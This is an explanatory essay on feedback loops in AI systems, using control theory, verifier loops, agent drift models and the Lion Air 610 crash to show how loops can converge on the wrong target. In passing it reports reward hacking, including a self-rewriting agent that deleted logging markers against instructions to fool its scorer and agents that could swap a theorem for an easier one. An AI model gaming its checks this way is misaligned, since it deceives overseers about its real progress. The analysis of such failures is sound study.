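# Self-correcting AI systems: when feedback loops return to their target, and when to trust them

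## What a correction loop is

A self-correcting system measures how far it is from a target state and acts to reduce the distance. Engineers have built such systems for centuries, such as the governors that kept steam engines at a steady speed, and they now build them around AI models. For example, a language model drafts a proof, a checker finds a gap, and the model writes another draft. A company monitors its deployed assistant for changes in behaviour and corrects them. Some experimental agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. The vocabulary for describing these systems comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system by measuring it. A household thermostat is a simple example.

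### The parts of the loop

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C. This is the target state, also called the set point or reference. A thermometer (the sensor) reads 17 °C, so the measured deviation is three degrees below the target. The controller, here a switch that lights the furnace, turns this deviation into an action. The plant is whatever the action changes, here the house with its heating. An open window is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the plant away from the target. The thermostat can respond without information about the window because the room cools, the reading falls and the furnace lights.

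The deviation is the true distance from the target, which can differ from the measured deviation. If the thermometer hangs above a radiator and reads two degrees too high, the furnace will shut off when the room is at 18 °C. The deviation is then two degrees, but the loop can act only on the measured deviation, which is zero.

A heater on a timer, with no thermometer, runs from six to eight whatever the temperature. Engineers call this an open loop, because no measurement of the result comes back to the controller. In a closed loop, the result is measured and shapes the next action. Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), explained the difference with a railway signalman. The signalman pulls a lever, but the switch may have frozen, or snow may have bent the signal arm. So every switch and signal has an indicator in the tower that shows its actual position, and the signalman has to act on the indicator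 rather than assume the equipment followed his order. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which accompanies a control textbook by Åström and Murray, lists three drawbacks of feedback: it can make a system unstable, it can carry the sensor's noise into the system's behaviour, and it can make the system more complex, because parts that were separate come to depend on one another.

Feedback is negative when the correction opposes the departure from the target, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace in a cold room. "Negative" refers to an arithmetic sign, not to criticism. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes negative feedback as a causal circle in which the effect of one action leads to a new action that makes the next error smaller. Asaro says the hard part of designing a useful machine is working out how to compute that reduction. Positive feedback adds to the departure instead.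 A microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound, until the room fills with a squeal. The same parts can produce either kind of feedback. A thermostat with its wires crossed, for example, would heat a room that was already too hot.

Wiener also described two neurological patients who illustrate different ways a loop can fail. One can move his legs on request, but disease has damaged the part of his spinal cord that receives sensation. He watches his feet as he walks, and he falls over if blindfolded. The other has full sensation but an injured cerebellum. When he reaches for a cigarette, his hand swings past it, then back past it again, and he never picks it up. Both men have healthy muscles, but the first has a failed sensor and the second a failed controller, so a remedy for one would not help the other.

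### Four loops in AI systems

The same parts turn up in AI systems at very different scales, from one answer to the design of the whole system.

| Loop | What it corrects (plant) | Target, and who sets it | Sensor | Controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model revises a proof | The model's current draft | A valid proof of a theorem that a person chose | A second model that looks for flaws | The step that returns the flaws for a new draft |
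| An assistant stays in character over long use | The assistant's behaviour | The operator's written instructions | A program that scores each reply | A rule that repeats the instructions |
| A fraud filter changes after release | The filter's threshold | A rate of false alarms that the bank chose | Investigators' verdicts | A rule that moves the threshold |
| An agent rewrites its own code | The agent's code | A score that researchers defined, or a goal that the agent picks | A scoring program | The agent itself |

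*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a clear case of the first loop. A prover model proposes a proof, and a verifier model, which acts as the loop's fallible sensor, accepts or rejects it. If the verifier rejects the proof, it returns evidence of the flaw and its location, and the prover receives both, along with the old proof, for the next round. The loop stops when the verifier accepts a proof or after a fixed number of rounds. An accepted proof then goes through stricter checks outside the loop. The prover translates it into the language of Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks each step of a formal proof, and the result has to pass a human check and then Lean itself.

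*CyberCorrect* (2026) writes self-correction in control-theory notation. The next answer is y(t+1) = G(x, y(t), u(t)), where G is the language model, x the task, y(t) the current answer and u(t) a prompt that asks for a particular repair. The paper defines the set point as an error-free output and labels it "implicit". A thermostat calculates its error by subtracting the measured temperature from the temperature set on its dial. A self-correction loop has no correct answer to compare against (if it had one, no revision would be needed), so the error detector has to estimate the error without one.

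One response is to read the sensor more often. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a similar loop for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The loop runs its verifier five times on a candidate solution and accepts the solution only if it passes every time. The paper calls the verifier quite reliable but gives no measured error rate for it. Repetition helps with intermittent errors but does much less about a flaw that the verifier misses every time, just as five readings of the thermometer above the radiator will agree.

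The target can also change. *RAIN* (2026), on agents that prove software correct in the Rocq proof assistant, points out that an agent could replace the theorem with an easier one, and Rocq would accept the proof. The RAIN verifier therefore records the theorem statement before the agent starts and compares it with the final version. It also rejects ways around the proof, such as new axioms elsewhere in the project, and ignores the agent's final claim that the work is complete.

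The second loop in the table succeeds by staying near a target, not by reaching a final answer. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes external controllers that monitor a model's outputs and send corrective signals, by analogy with physical control systems. Suppose a pharmacy instructs its assistant to answer questions about opening hours and orders and never to suggest a dose. Over two hundred messages with an insistent customer, the replies might drift towards medical advice. A second program scores each reply for its distance from the instructions and inserts them into the conversation again when the score passes a limit. Any customer message could be a disturbance, so the loop runs for as long as the conversation lasts. Because the target is written in prose, the scoring program also has to determine whether a reply such as "most adults take two" suggests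 a dose before it can measure the distance.

The fraud filter, also an invented example, corrects itself more slowly. Say the filter blocks payments with a risk score above 0.80, and the bank wants no more than 5 in 100 blocked payments to be legitimate. Shopping habits change after release, investigators find that 12 in 100 are legitimate, and the bank's rule raises the threshold to 0.85. Retraining the model on new cases would be the same kind of loop, but it would adjust millions of numbers instead of one. The sensor is the group of investigators, whose verdicts arrive weeks late. They review only blocked payments, so their measurements would miss a rise in fraud that the filter lets through.

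In the last loop, unlike in a thermostat, the system can change the parts that do the correcting. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own code over many generations. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to reduce how often the agent hallucinated tool use, such as a test run that never happened. Their scoring function detected real tool use through special markers in the agent's log. One version of the agent made some real progress. Another scored highly because it had removed the logging of the markers, against explicit instructions, which left the function nothing to detect. The researchers had hidden the scoring function from the agent during these rewrites, and they report that such behaviour was more frequent when they did not hide it.

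That striking example comes from one experiment. *SpecBench* (2026) reprints in an appendix an earlier study in which coding agents improved programs against public tests while the researchers kept other tasks hidden. In 73.8% of the runs on GPU code and 46.8% of those on algorithm design, the public score rose with no gain on the hidden tasks. These figures would include programs that merely fit the public tests too closely, as well as any tampering, but they suggest that a gap between the score and the real goal is common in loops of this type.

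People choose the target in all of these cases, but in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) the agent can choose it. The agent begins each session with no memory except the files it saved earlier. It is instructed to pursue the capability named in a mission file if there is one, and otherwise to choose its own. A separate scorer evaluates the saved program from each iteration on held-out data. Without an outside measure like this, progress towards a target the agent chose for itself would be no evidence of whether anyone else should welcome it.

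### Correction, recalibration and confidence calibration

Writers on self-correction use similar words for three different things, two of which the fraud filter illustrates. A correction fixes one output. When a customer telephones about a blocked payment and an investigator releases it, the filter is unchanged and will block the same sort of payment tomorrow. Recalibration changes the system's parameters, thresholds or reference, for example by raising the filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, so it affects every later output. A bad recalibration can therefore keep causing errors until somebody notices, while a bad correction affects only one case.

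Confidence calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. It is a property of the system, not an act. If the filter labels a group of payments "90% likely to be fraud" and 90 in 100 of them turn out to be fraud, its confidence is well calibrated for that group.

Good calibration does not show that a system can find its own mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 90% confidence in every answer, and gets 700 right. An engineer can completely fix its poor calibration by making it state 70% every time, but the same 300 answers will still be wrong. The new figure doesn't help to find them, because the right answers carry the same 70%. Confidence is useful for a correction loop when it tends to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

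(Machine-learning papers add to the muddle by using "recalibration" for the narrow job of adjusting stated probabilities until they match frequencies. That is one instance of recalibration in the broad sense, with confidence as the thing adjusted.)

The three overlap in practice. For example, a designer may have a model revise any answer in which it states less than 60% confidence. Stated confidence is then the loop's sensor, and overconfidence is a measurement error. When the reading is too high, the model leaves wrong answers unrevised.

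### Origins, and two questions about any loop

The mathematics of such loops goes back to Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868), a paper on the devices that keep a machine's speed nearly uniform when its load or driving power changes. According to the James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015), engineers and scientists largely overlooked the paper until 1948, when Wiener's book named the field of control and communication cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman. Wiener credited Maxwell and noted that "governor" comes from a Latin corruption of the same word. *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts how Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow had already applied one analysis of purposeful behaviour to machines, animals and people in a 1943 paper. In the same decade, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four units,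 each of which had a pivoted magnet and sent current to the others. When a magnet swung too far from its centre, a stepping switch changed the wiring to another setting, which Ashby had drawn from a table of random numbers, and kept changing it until the magnets settled. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine responds to deviations by changing its own structure and rests only when the critical variable is back within limits. The homeostat is a forerunner of the agent that rewrites its own code, but Ashby fixed its limits and the machine could not change them.

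Two questions apply to every loop from the governor onwards, and Maxwell's paper contains both. One is whether the loop converges, meaning that repeated corrections bring the system to a fixed resting point. Maxwell wrote that a disturbance can grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing ever more widely or swing ever less. Only the two that die away are acceptable in a governor. Correcting more strongly can make a governor less stable. Maxwell reported that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had adjusted one to regulate more and more rapidly, until it broke into a dancing motion and the main shaft began to jerk.

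The other question is whether the loop converges to the right place. Jenkin's governor also had a weakness here, because its normal speed depended partly on the friction between two surfaces, and nobody could keep those surfaces in constant condition. If the friction changed, the normal speed could shift, and a governor that was working perfectly would hold the engine steady at the new speed.

An AI loop can pass the first test and fail the second in this way. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 2% of bad proofs, and a model that cannot solve the problem submits 50 bad proofs. If the verifier's errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance that it accepts at least one of them, which ends the loop. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) addresses the harder case where the model also adapts to the verifier's earlier responses and so can search for its weaknesses. A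 verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can then accumulate false acceptances. The paper proposes a stopping procedure that keeps the expected share of false acceptances below a level the user chooses in advance.

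## When a loop returns to its target

Whether a loop converges depends mostly on how strongly it corrects and how old its measurements are. Even a loop that controls a single number shows both effects. Some researchers now use this simple loop, with a little noise added, to model AI agents that drift from their instructions.

### Gain

Let x(t) be the deviation at step t, and assume for now that the sensor reports it exactly. At each step the controller removes k times the deviation, where k is the gain. What remains is the next deviation:

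x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t)

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k, so after t steps the deviation is (1 − k)^t times its starting value. It shrinks to zero if 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means k must lie between 0 and 2.

If the deviation starts at 8, a gain of 0.5 halves it at each step: 8, 4, 2, 1. A gain of 1 removes all of it in one step. With a gain of 1.5, the first correction subtracts 12, and the deviation goes from 8 to −4, then 2, then −1. Each correction overshoots the target, but the deviation still halves in size, so the loop converges. At a gain of 2, the deviation alternates between 8 and −8 forever, and above 2 it grows in size at each step. A negative gain would be positive feedback.

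The gain k combines how strongly the controller corrects with how strongly the plant responds, and the designer may control only the first. The operator of the pharmacy assistant can choose the wording of a reminder, but not how much a given model reacts to it. If a new model reacts twice as strongly, a gain of 1 becomes 2, and the assistant could swing between giving medical advice and refusing to discuss opening hours. Engineers therefore keep the gain well below the limit. IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* describes the gain margin, a measure of how far a loop is from instability, as a practical design target. A loop with k = 0.5 has a gain margin of 4, since its gain could quadruple before it stopped converging.

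### Delay

Now suppose that each measurement arrives one step late. The controller still removes k times the deviation, but it uses the deviation from the step before:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

Suppose a disturbance pushes the system from 0 to 8. The controller's latest reading is still 0, so it does nothing, and the deviation stays at 8 for a second step. The table compares the two loops from there.

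| Gain k | Current measurement | Measurement one step old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5, 1.9, 1.4 | 8, 8, 6, 4, 2.5, 1.5, 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 8, 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1 |
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 | 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29 |

In the last row, the delayed controller subtracts 12 from 8 and reaches −4, just as the controller without a delay did. But its next reading is still 8, so it subtracts another 12 and reaches −16. By the time it starts correcting in the other direction, the deviation is twice as large as it was at the start.

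The limit on k comes from solutions in which every step multiplies the deviation by some number z. Substituting such a solution into the equation gives z² − z + k = 0, whose two roots multiply to k. When k is above 1/4, the roots are complex conjugates, so each has size √k. The deviation then oscillates, and the oscillation dies away only if √k is below 1. For positive k up to 1/4, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the deviation shrinks without oscillating. The delayed loop is therefore stable only for k between 0 and 1. At k = 1.5, which was safe with prompt measurements, the swings grow by about 22% per step.

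Longer delays lower the limit further, to about 0.62 for measurements two steps old and 0.35 for those four steps old. The fraud filter has this problem because its verdicts arrive late. If the bank moved its threshold every week using verdicts that were four weeks old, even correcting only half of the measured excess each time would produce ever wider swings. The bank could make smaller corrections, or wait to see the effect of one correction before making the next. A prover and a verifier that take turns avoid the problem because the verdict always concerns the current draft.

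### Constant disturbances and integral action

So far the disturbance has struck once and gone away. Suppose instead that something pushes the system by the same amount d at every step:

x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t) + d

The loop rests where the correction k·x equals the push d, which is at x = d/k. With k = 0.5 and d = 1, a deviation of 8 falls to 5, 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375 on its way to 2. Engineers call the remaining gap a steady-state offset. The loop converges, but it can't settle at zero, because a controller that responds only to the present deviation would apply no correction there and the push would move the loop away again. In the same way, a heater whose output is proportional to the temperature shortfall has to leave the room a little cold on a freezing day.

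Raising the gain shrinks the offset, but IEEE warns that it can also make the system oscillate more. The limits on k also limit how small the offset can get. If the measurements are prompt, k must stay below 2, so the offset is always more than d/2. With measurements one step old, the offset is more than d, and with measurements four steps old, it is nearly 3d at best.

The usual remedy is integral action. The controller keeps a running total s(t) of all the deviations so far, including the current one, and adds a correction proportional to that total. If h is the gain on the total, the loop becomes

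x(t+1) = (1 − k)·x(t) − h·s(t) + d

The loop can settle only when the total stops changing, which happens only when the deviation is zero. The total then equals d/h, and its share of the correction exactly cancels the push, without anyone having to know d in advance. Stanford's lecture *Integral action* expresses the same idea in terms of frequency: integral action gives the loop infinite gain for a constant error, and hence zero steady-state error. Any constant error, however small, adds up until the correction is big enough to remove it.

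The total can also carry the system past the target. Switching on integral action with h = 0.5 in the loop that was resting at 2 makes the deviation go 2, 1, 0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.125 and so on towards zero. When the deviation first reaches 0, the total is 3, but a total of 2 would be enough to cancel the push. The extra correction drives the system below the target, where it has to spend time because only negative deviations can bring the total down. After the first value, these are the numbers from the delayed loop with k = 0.5, divided by four. The resemblance makes sense, since a running total consists mostly of old measurements.

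With k = 0.5, the loop converges only if h is between 0 and 3. The Stanford lecture compares integral gains of 0, 0.2, 2 and 8 in a different example and chooses about 2. *Integral Feedback* (2025), from an MIT control course, says that an integral term usually worsens stability and that designers often adjust the other terms to compensate.

Overshoot is worse when the correction has a limit. A heater at full power can't respond to a growing total, but the total keeps growing, and the controller will need a long time to bring it back down after the room is warm. Engineers call this windup. A monitor that can insert only one reminder per reply would have the same problem if it kept a running total of an assistant's lapses. Integral action cancels a push completely only if the push is constant. If the push grows by r at every step, the loop settles at an offset of r/h.

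### Stability and basins of attraction

The loop with a gain of 2 neither settles nor diverges, so "stable" needs a more careful definition. We can write the loop as x(t+1) = f(x(t)), with a fixed point x* where f(x*) = x*. The standard definitions come from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

The fixed point is Lyapunov stable if, for any chosen distance, a system that starts close enough to the point stays within that distance of it. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0) − x*| < δ implies |x(t) − x*| < ε for all later t. The loop with a gain of 2 meets this definition because a deviation of 8 never grows beyond 8.

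The fixed point x* is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and x(t) approaches x* from every starting point close enough to it. People normally want this kind of stability from a correction loop.

The basin of attraction of x* is the set of starting points from which the system converges to x*, {x(0) : x(t) → x* as t → ∞}. A ball in a bowl settles at the bottom if friction slows it, rolls back and forth forever without friction, and never comes back if a push sends it over the rim, which is the edge of the basin.

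For the loop with k between 0 and 2 and no delay, the basin includes every starting point, because the same multiplication applies to deviations of any size. Real corrections usually have limits. Suppose that an assistant's deviation would grow by 20% per step without correction, because earlier lapses stay in the conversation and encourage more. The controller removes 70% of the current deviation, but never more than 2 units. Small deviations then halve at every step. A deviation of 8 falls slowly at first, to 7.6, 7.1 and 6.5, and then faster. A deviation of 12 grows to 12.4, 12.9 and 13.5, and keeps growing. The dividing line is at 10, where the growth in one step equals the largest possible correction. A tester who tried only deviations up to 8 would see the assistant recover every time and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it would recover from any deviation.

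Lyapunov also found a way to prove convergence without calculating any paths. It requires a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the simplest loop, V = x² works. Each step multiplies V by (1 − k)², which is below 1 exactly when k is between 0 and 2. The method is more useful when nobody can predict the path, as in a system with random noise.

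### Random drift in AI agents

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes such a model for AI agents that have to follow written rules over long sessions. D(t) is a drift score between 0 and 1 that combines broken rules with unusual patterns of action. It changes according to

dD = (α − γ·D) dt + σ dW

The drift rate α is a constant push away from the reference behaviour, and the recovery rate γ sets how strongly enforcement pulls the agent back. The noise level σ is the size of the random fluctuations, which come from W, a continuous random walk. Over one turn of a conversation, the equation is approximately

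D(t+1) = (1 − γ)·D(t) + α + σ·ε(t)

where ε(t) is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Apart from the noise, this is the loop with a constant push, with γ in place of k and α in place of d. Its long-run mean is α/γ, which is the same steady-state offset as d/k.

Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains it as a balance between a steady pull and random shocks, in which the influence of each old shock fades exponentially. (The book uses α for the pull, which is γ here.)

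Lyapunov's method gives the spread of D around its long-run mean. Let e be the distance between D and that mean, and let V = e². Recovery shrinks the average of V at the rate 2γ, while noise adds σ² to it per unit of time. The two effects balance when the average of V equals σ²/(2γ). The drift keeps fluctuating, but its distribution converges to a normal distribution with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ).

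If α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2, with one turn as the unit of time, the drift score without recovery would rise by 0.02 per turn on average and reach 1 after about 50 turns. With recovery, the long-run mean is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, and an agent that starts with no drift gets halfway there in about three and a half turns. If σ is 0.02, the variance is 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. By the same theorem, the chance that drift exceeds its mean by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). In this example, drift would be above 0.2 less than 1% of the time.

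Bhardwaj's condition for bounded drift is that the recovery rate γ be larger than α. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls this the design criterion and states that it guarantees expected drift below 1. But the drift score can't exceed 1 anyway. With α = 0.02, a γ of 0.021 would satisfy the criterion and leave mean drift at 0.95, close to the worst possible behaviour. To keep the mean below 0.1, γ has to be more than ten times α.

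Keeping the drift itself below a limit, and not just its mean, takes more again. Bhardwaj gives a rule for this. To stay below D_max with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough for γ to be the larger root of

D_max²·γ² − (2α·D_max + σ²·ln(1/ε))·γ + α² = 0

With the numbers above, a limit of 0.1 and a probability of 99%, γ comes to about 0.5, or 25 times α. For a limit of 0.05 it is about 1.42, or 71 times α. (The paper also offers a simpler approximation, which doesn't follow from the quadratic. In the second case it gives about 1.01, which is too low.)

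The limits on gain become a problem at a recovery rate (γ) of 1.42. The original equation allows any γ, however large, because it treats correction as instant and continuous. But an agent acts in turns, and Bhardwaj's enforcement software checks it once per turn. If correction also happens once per turn, a γ of 1.42 overshoots the target every time, and the loop diverges if its readings are one turn old. Even with fresh readings, the variance in the turn-by-turn version is σ²/(γ(2 − γ)), which is smallest at γ = 1 and rises beyond it. With these values of α and σ, no recovery rate would keep drift below 0.05 more than about 95% of the time, because each turn adds noise that the controller can correct only afterwards.

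### What these results assume

All of these calculations assume that the equation has the right form. That is reasonable for the thermostat, since physicists know how a room loses heat, but the evidence is weak for AI agents. Bhardwaj fitted the equation to 12-turn sessions with four language models, and the fits explained between 49% and 75% of the variation in drift. A process that starts near zero and settles should rise quickly and then flatten, but drift in these sessions was steady at first and rose in the second half. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it stayed around 0.08 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.17 by the twelfth. Twelve turns may be too few to see where it would have stopped.

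A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the model. Bhardwaj ran six-turn sessions with and without the recovery mechanism, and each of the four models had the same mean drift in both conditions, to three decimal places. If recovery supplies the pull γ, removing it should have raised the mean. The experiment therefore gives no sign that recovery reduced drift. Bhardwaj takes the result as confirmation that drift monitoring works independently of enforcement, which may be right. In the second paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues say they took the drift equation from the first and did not measure it again.

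The results also assume constant rates. A more insistent customer might double α, which would also double the long-run mean. A new version of the model could change all three parameters at once, and a controller that rewrites itself could change γ while it runs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, notes that a quantitative robustness theorem for Bhardwaj's framework "remains open". Such a theorem would quantify how much of the guarantee still holds when conditions change.

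Even with constant rates, the long-run distribution may describe a short session poorly. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2, an agent that starts at a drift of 0.5 would still have an average drift of about 0.22 after six turns, more than twice the long-run mean. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the bounds can be too optimistic for sessions this short.

Finally, the calculations treat the measured deviation as the true one. Integral action drives only the measured deviation to zero, so with the thermometer above the radiator, even a loop that meets every stability condition given here would hold the room at 18 °C.

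## Stable loops that settle in the wrong place

A sensor with a constant error is enough to make a loop converge to the wrong state. As before, x is the true deviation and k is the gain. Suppose the sensor adds a fixed amount b, its bias, so that it reports x + b. The loop becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·(x(t) + b)

The loop stops correcting when x + b is zero, so it settles at x = −b. At that point the reading equals the target, but the true state equals the target minus b.

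Suppose a thermostat has a target of 20 °C, a gain of 0.5 and a thermometer that reads 3 degrees low (b = −3). A room that starts at 17 °C warms to 20, 21.5, 22.25 and then 22.6. After the first step the room is at the target, but the thermometer shows 17, so the furnace stays on. The room eventually settles at 23 °C, where the thermometer shows 20.

### Why stronger correction doesn't help

The gain k does not affect this resting point. If e = x + b is the distance from it, the equation becomes e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t), the same as for a loop with an accurate sensor. The room therefore returns to 23 °C after a disturbance as dependably as a room with an accurate sensor returns to 20 °C. A false fixed point is a stable resting point that differs from the target.

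A weak controller can do better than a strong one. Suppose a draught cools the room by 1 degree per step (d = −1). The loop then settles at x = d/k − b. With k = 0.5, the room settles at 21 °C and the display shows 18. An engineer who sees the two-degree shortfall on the display might raise the gain to 1, which puts the room at 22 °C and the display at 19. Adding integral action removes the remaining measured deviation and brings the room to 23 °C. Each change moves the room a degree further from the target, even though the display gets a degree closer.

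Integral action also counteracts attempts to fix the problem from outside. If a resident finds the room stuffy and opens a window, the controller responds to the cold air as it would to any other constant push, by supplying enough heat to cancel it.

### Kinds of misjudgement

The same biased thermometer misjudges the room in different ways at different temperatures.

| Room | Display | What the controller does | Misjudgement |
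| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 °C | 14 °C | Heats twice as much as it should | Wrong size |
| 20 °C | 17 °C | Heats a room that is already right | False alarm |
| 22 °C | 19 °C | Heats a room that needs to cool | Wrong direction |
| 23 °C | 20 °C | Nothing | Missed deviation |

Other faults can cause each of these separately, with different effects on the loop.

While a sensor misses a deviation, the loop doesn't correct it, and any steady push accumulates. If the sensor misses half of the deviations at random, the average gain halves and the steady-state offset doubles. In a loop that stops when it finds no error, such as the prover and verifier, a single miss ends the process with the wrong answer.

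A false alarm triggers a correction that moves the system off its target. A thermostat recovers at the next accurate reading, but a model that rewrites a correct proof may not return to a correct version unless the designer has kept the old draft.

If the sensor gets only the size of the deviation wrong, reporting g times the true value, the resting point is still correct. But the effective gain becomes g·k, so a large enough exaggeration makes the loop unstable. A negative g means the sensor has the direction wrong. With k = 0.5 and g = −1, a deviation of 8 grows to 12, 18 and then 27. People tend to notice such a runaway. The biased thermometer is harder to catch because it gets the direction wrong only between 20 and 23 °C, and then the room settles.

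The target can also be wrong. If someone sets the dial to 23 by mistake, an accurate thermometer and a sound controller will hold the room at 23 °C. The room behaves exactly as it does with the biased thermometer and the dial at 20, but the repair is different. With a thermostat, you can tell which fault it is by looking at the dial. It is harder to tell when the target is written in prose. If the pharmacy's scoring program passes the reply "most adults take two", the program may have failed to detect a suggested dose, or its author may have meant something narrower by "suggested dose".

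### Observability

Imagine two houses with the same controller. The first starts at 17 °C and has the thermometer that reads 3 degrees low. The second starts at 14 °C and has an accurate one. Both displays show 14, 17, 18.5 and 19.25, and both furnaces receive the same commands. No program that has only these records can tell the houses apart.

Control theorists call a system observable if its inputs and sensor readings over some finite time are enough to work out its complete state. Suppose a linear system with n state variables follows x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) and has readings y(t) = C·x(t). It is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CA^(n−1) has rank n, meaning that it contains n linearly independent rows.

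In the heating example, the unknown state is the deviation x and the bias b. Neither changes without a correction, so A is the identity matrix. The sensor measures their sum, so C = (1 1). Both rows of the stack are (1 1), so its rank is 1 instead of 2. The readings determine x + b, but not x or b separately.

Real houses leak heat. If a fraction λ of the deviation disappears at each step, the rows become (1, 1) and (1 − λ, 1) and the rank is 2, so the system becomes observable. A house at 23 °C burns more fuel than one at 20 °C, and someone who knew the leak rate and the outside temperature could work out the bias from the excess. But an unknown constant draught would explain the excess just as well, so adding it to the list of unknowns makes the system unobservable again.

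A second thermometer with independent errors is a more practical remedy. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, although the disagreement doesn't show which.

### Lion Air flight 610

Lion Air flight 610 had a second sensor that the correcting system did not use. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the sea about 11 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, gives a second-by-second account.

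The relevant measurement was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls. The 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side. A new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), trimmed the nose down when the angle was high, but only in manual flight with the flaps up. It took its reading from one sensor. The day before the accident, engineers had replaced the left sensor with one that had a bias of 21°. The installation test did not catch the bias, and the engineer did not record the test values.

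At one point in the flight, the left sensor read 18° and the right one −3°, and MCAS was using the left one. After the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes. The pilots trimmed the nose up each time, but their input also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to keep up. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, and the crew could no longer hold altitude.

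The false alarm could not clear because no correction affected the bias. The left reading would have returned to normal only if the aircraft's true angle of attack had been 21° below normal, which is impossible in level flight. This makes it a worse case than the thermostat, which settles at a temperature people can live in.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. They then broke the loop by switching off the electric trim, and flew on to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel. The captain later reported several symptoms but did not mention switching off the trim.

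During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations of MCAS. According to KNKT, they judged these no worse than a single false activation because they assumed the pilots would trim out each one. The safety of the automatic loop thus depended on a human loop around it, but the manuals and training did not mention MCAS, and the aircraft had no working alert for disagreement between the sensors. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the reliance on a single sensor as one of the investigation's nine contributing factors.

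After the investigation, Boeing announced that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would be limited so that pilots could override it with the control column. Comparing the sensors would not help if both were wrong in the same way, but the other two changes would still limit the damage.

### Controllers that rely on estimates

Many controllers can't measure everything they need and have to estimate the rest. The standard method is a Kalman filter, which uses a model of the plant to predict the next state and then adjusts the prediction when a reading arrives. An imperfect model can make the estimates wrong even if the sensor is accurate, and this can make the loop unstable.

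By the 1970s, engineers had a well-understood method for optimal control, the linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. It is very robust if it measures the full state. Ursu and Toader note that the loop then stays stable if its gain falls by up to half or rises by any amount. (This holds for controllers that act continuously. The upper limit on k in the thermostat example comes from correcting in steps.) Adding a Kalman filter gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, regulator. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that this combination has no guaranteed stability margins.

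Doyle proved it with one counterexample, a plant with two state variables and a single measurement. Let m be the ratio of the plant's true gain to the gain that the filter assumes. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0

where d grows with the strength of the disturbances in the design and f grows with the weight on deviations. Both are always above 4, so the true gain can never be more than 6.25% above the assumed one. If d and f are both 10, an error of just over 1% makes the loop unstable, and a designer who chooses larger values can make the margin as small as desired. Every one of these controllers is optimal for the model that the designer gave it.

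The result rules out a general guarantee for controllers with estimated states, but it does not show that all of them are fragile. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. Ursu and Toader describe LQG/LTR, a later method that engineers developed to counteract the weakness. The result does not apply directly to language models, which do not obey known linear equations.

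A proof of stability for a controller that acts on the true state does not cover a controller that acts on an estimate. I think this warning does carry over to AI, but only by analogy. It applies to Bhardwaj's bounds on agent drift, which treat the drift score as the drift itself.

### Confident errors in language models

People often take a confident error by a language model as a sign of fragile reasoning that a small change in the question would upset. Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, suggests that some of these errors may instead be stable. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, illustrates the idea with a linear model:

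z(t+1) = A·z(t) + b + noise

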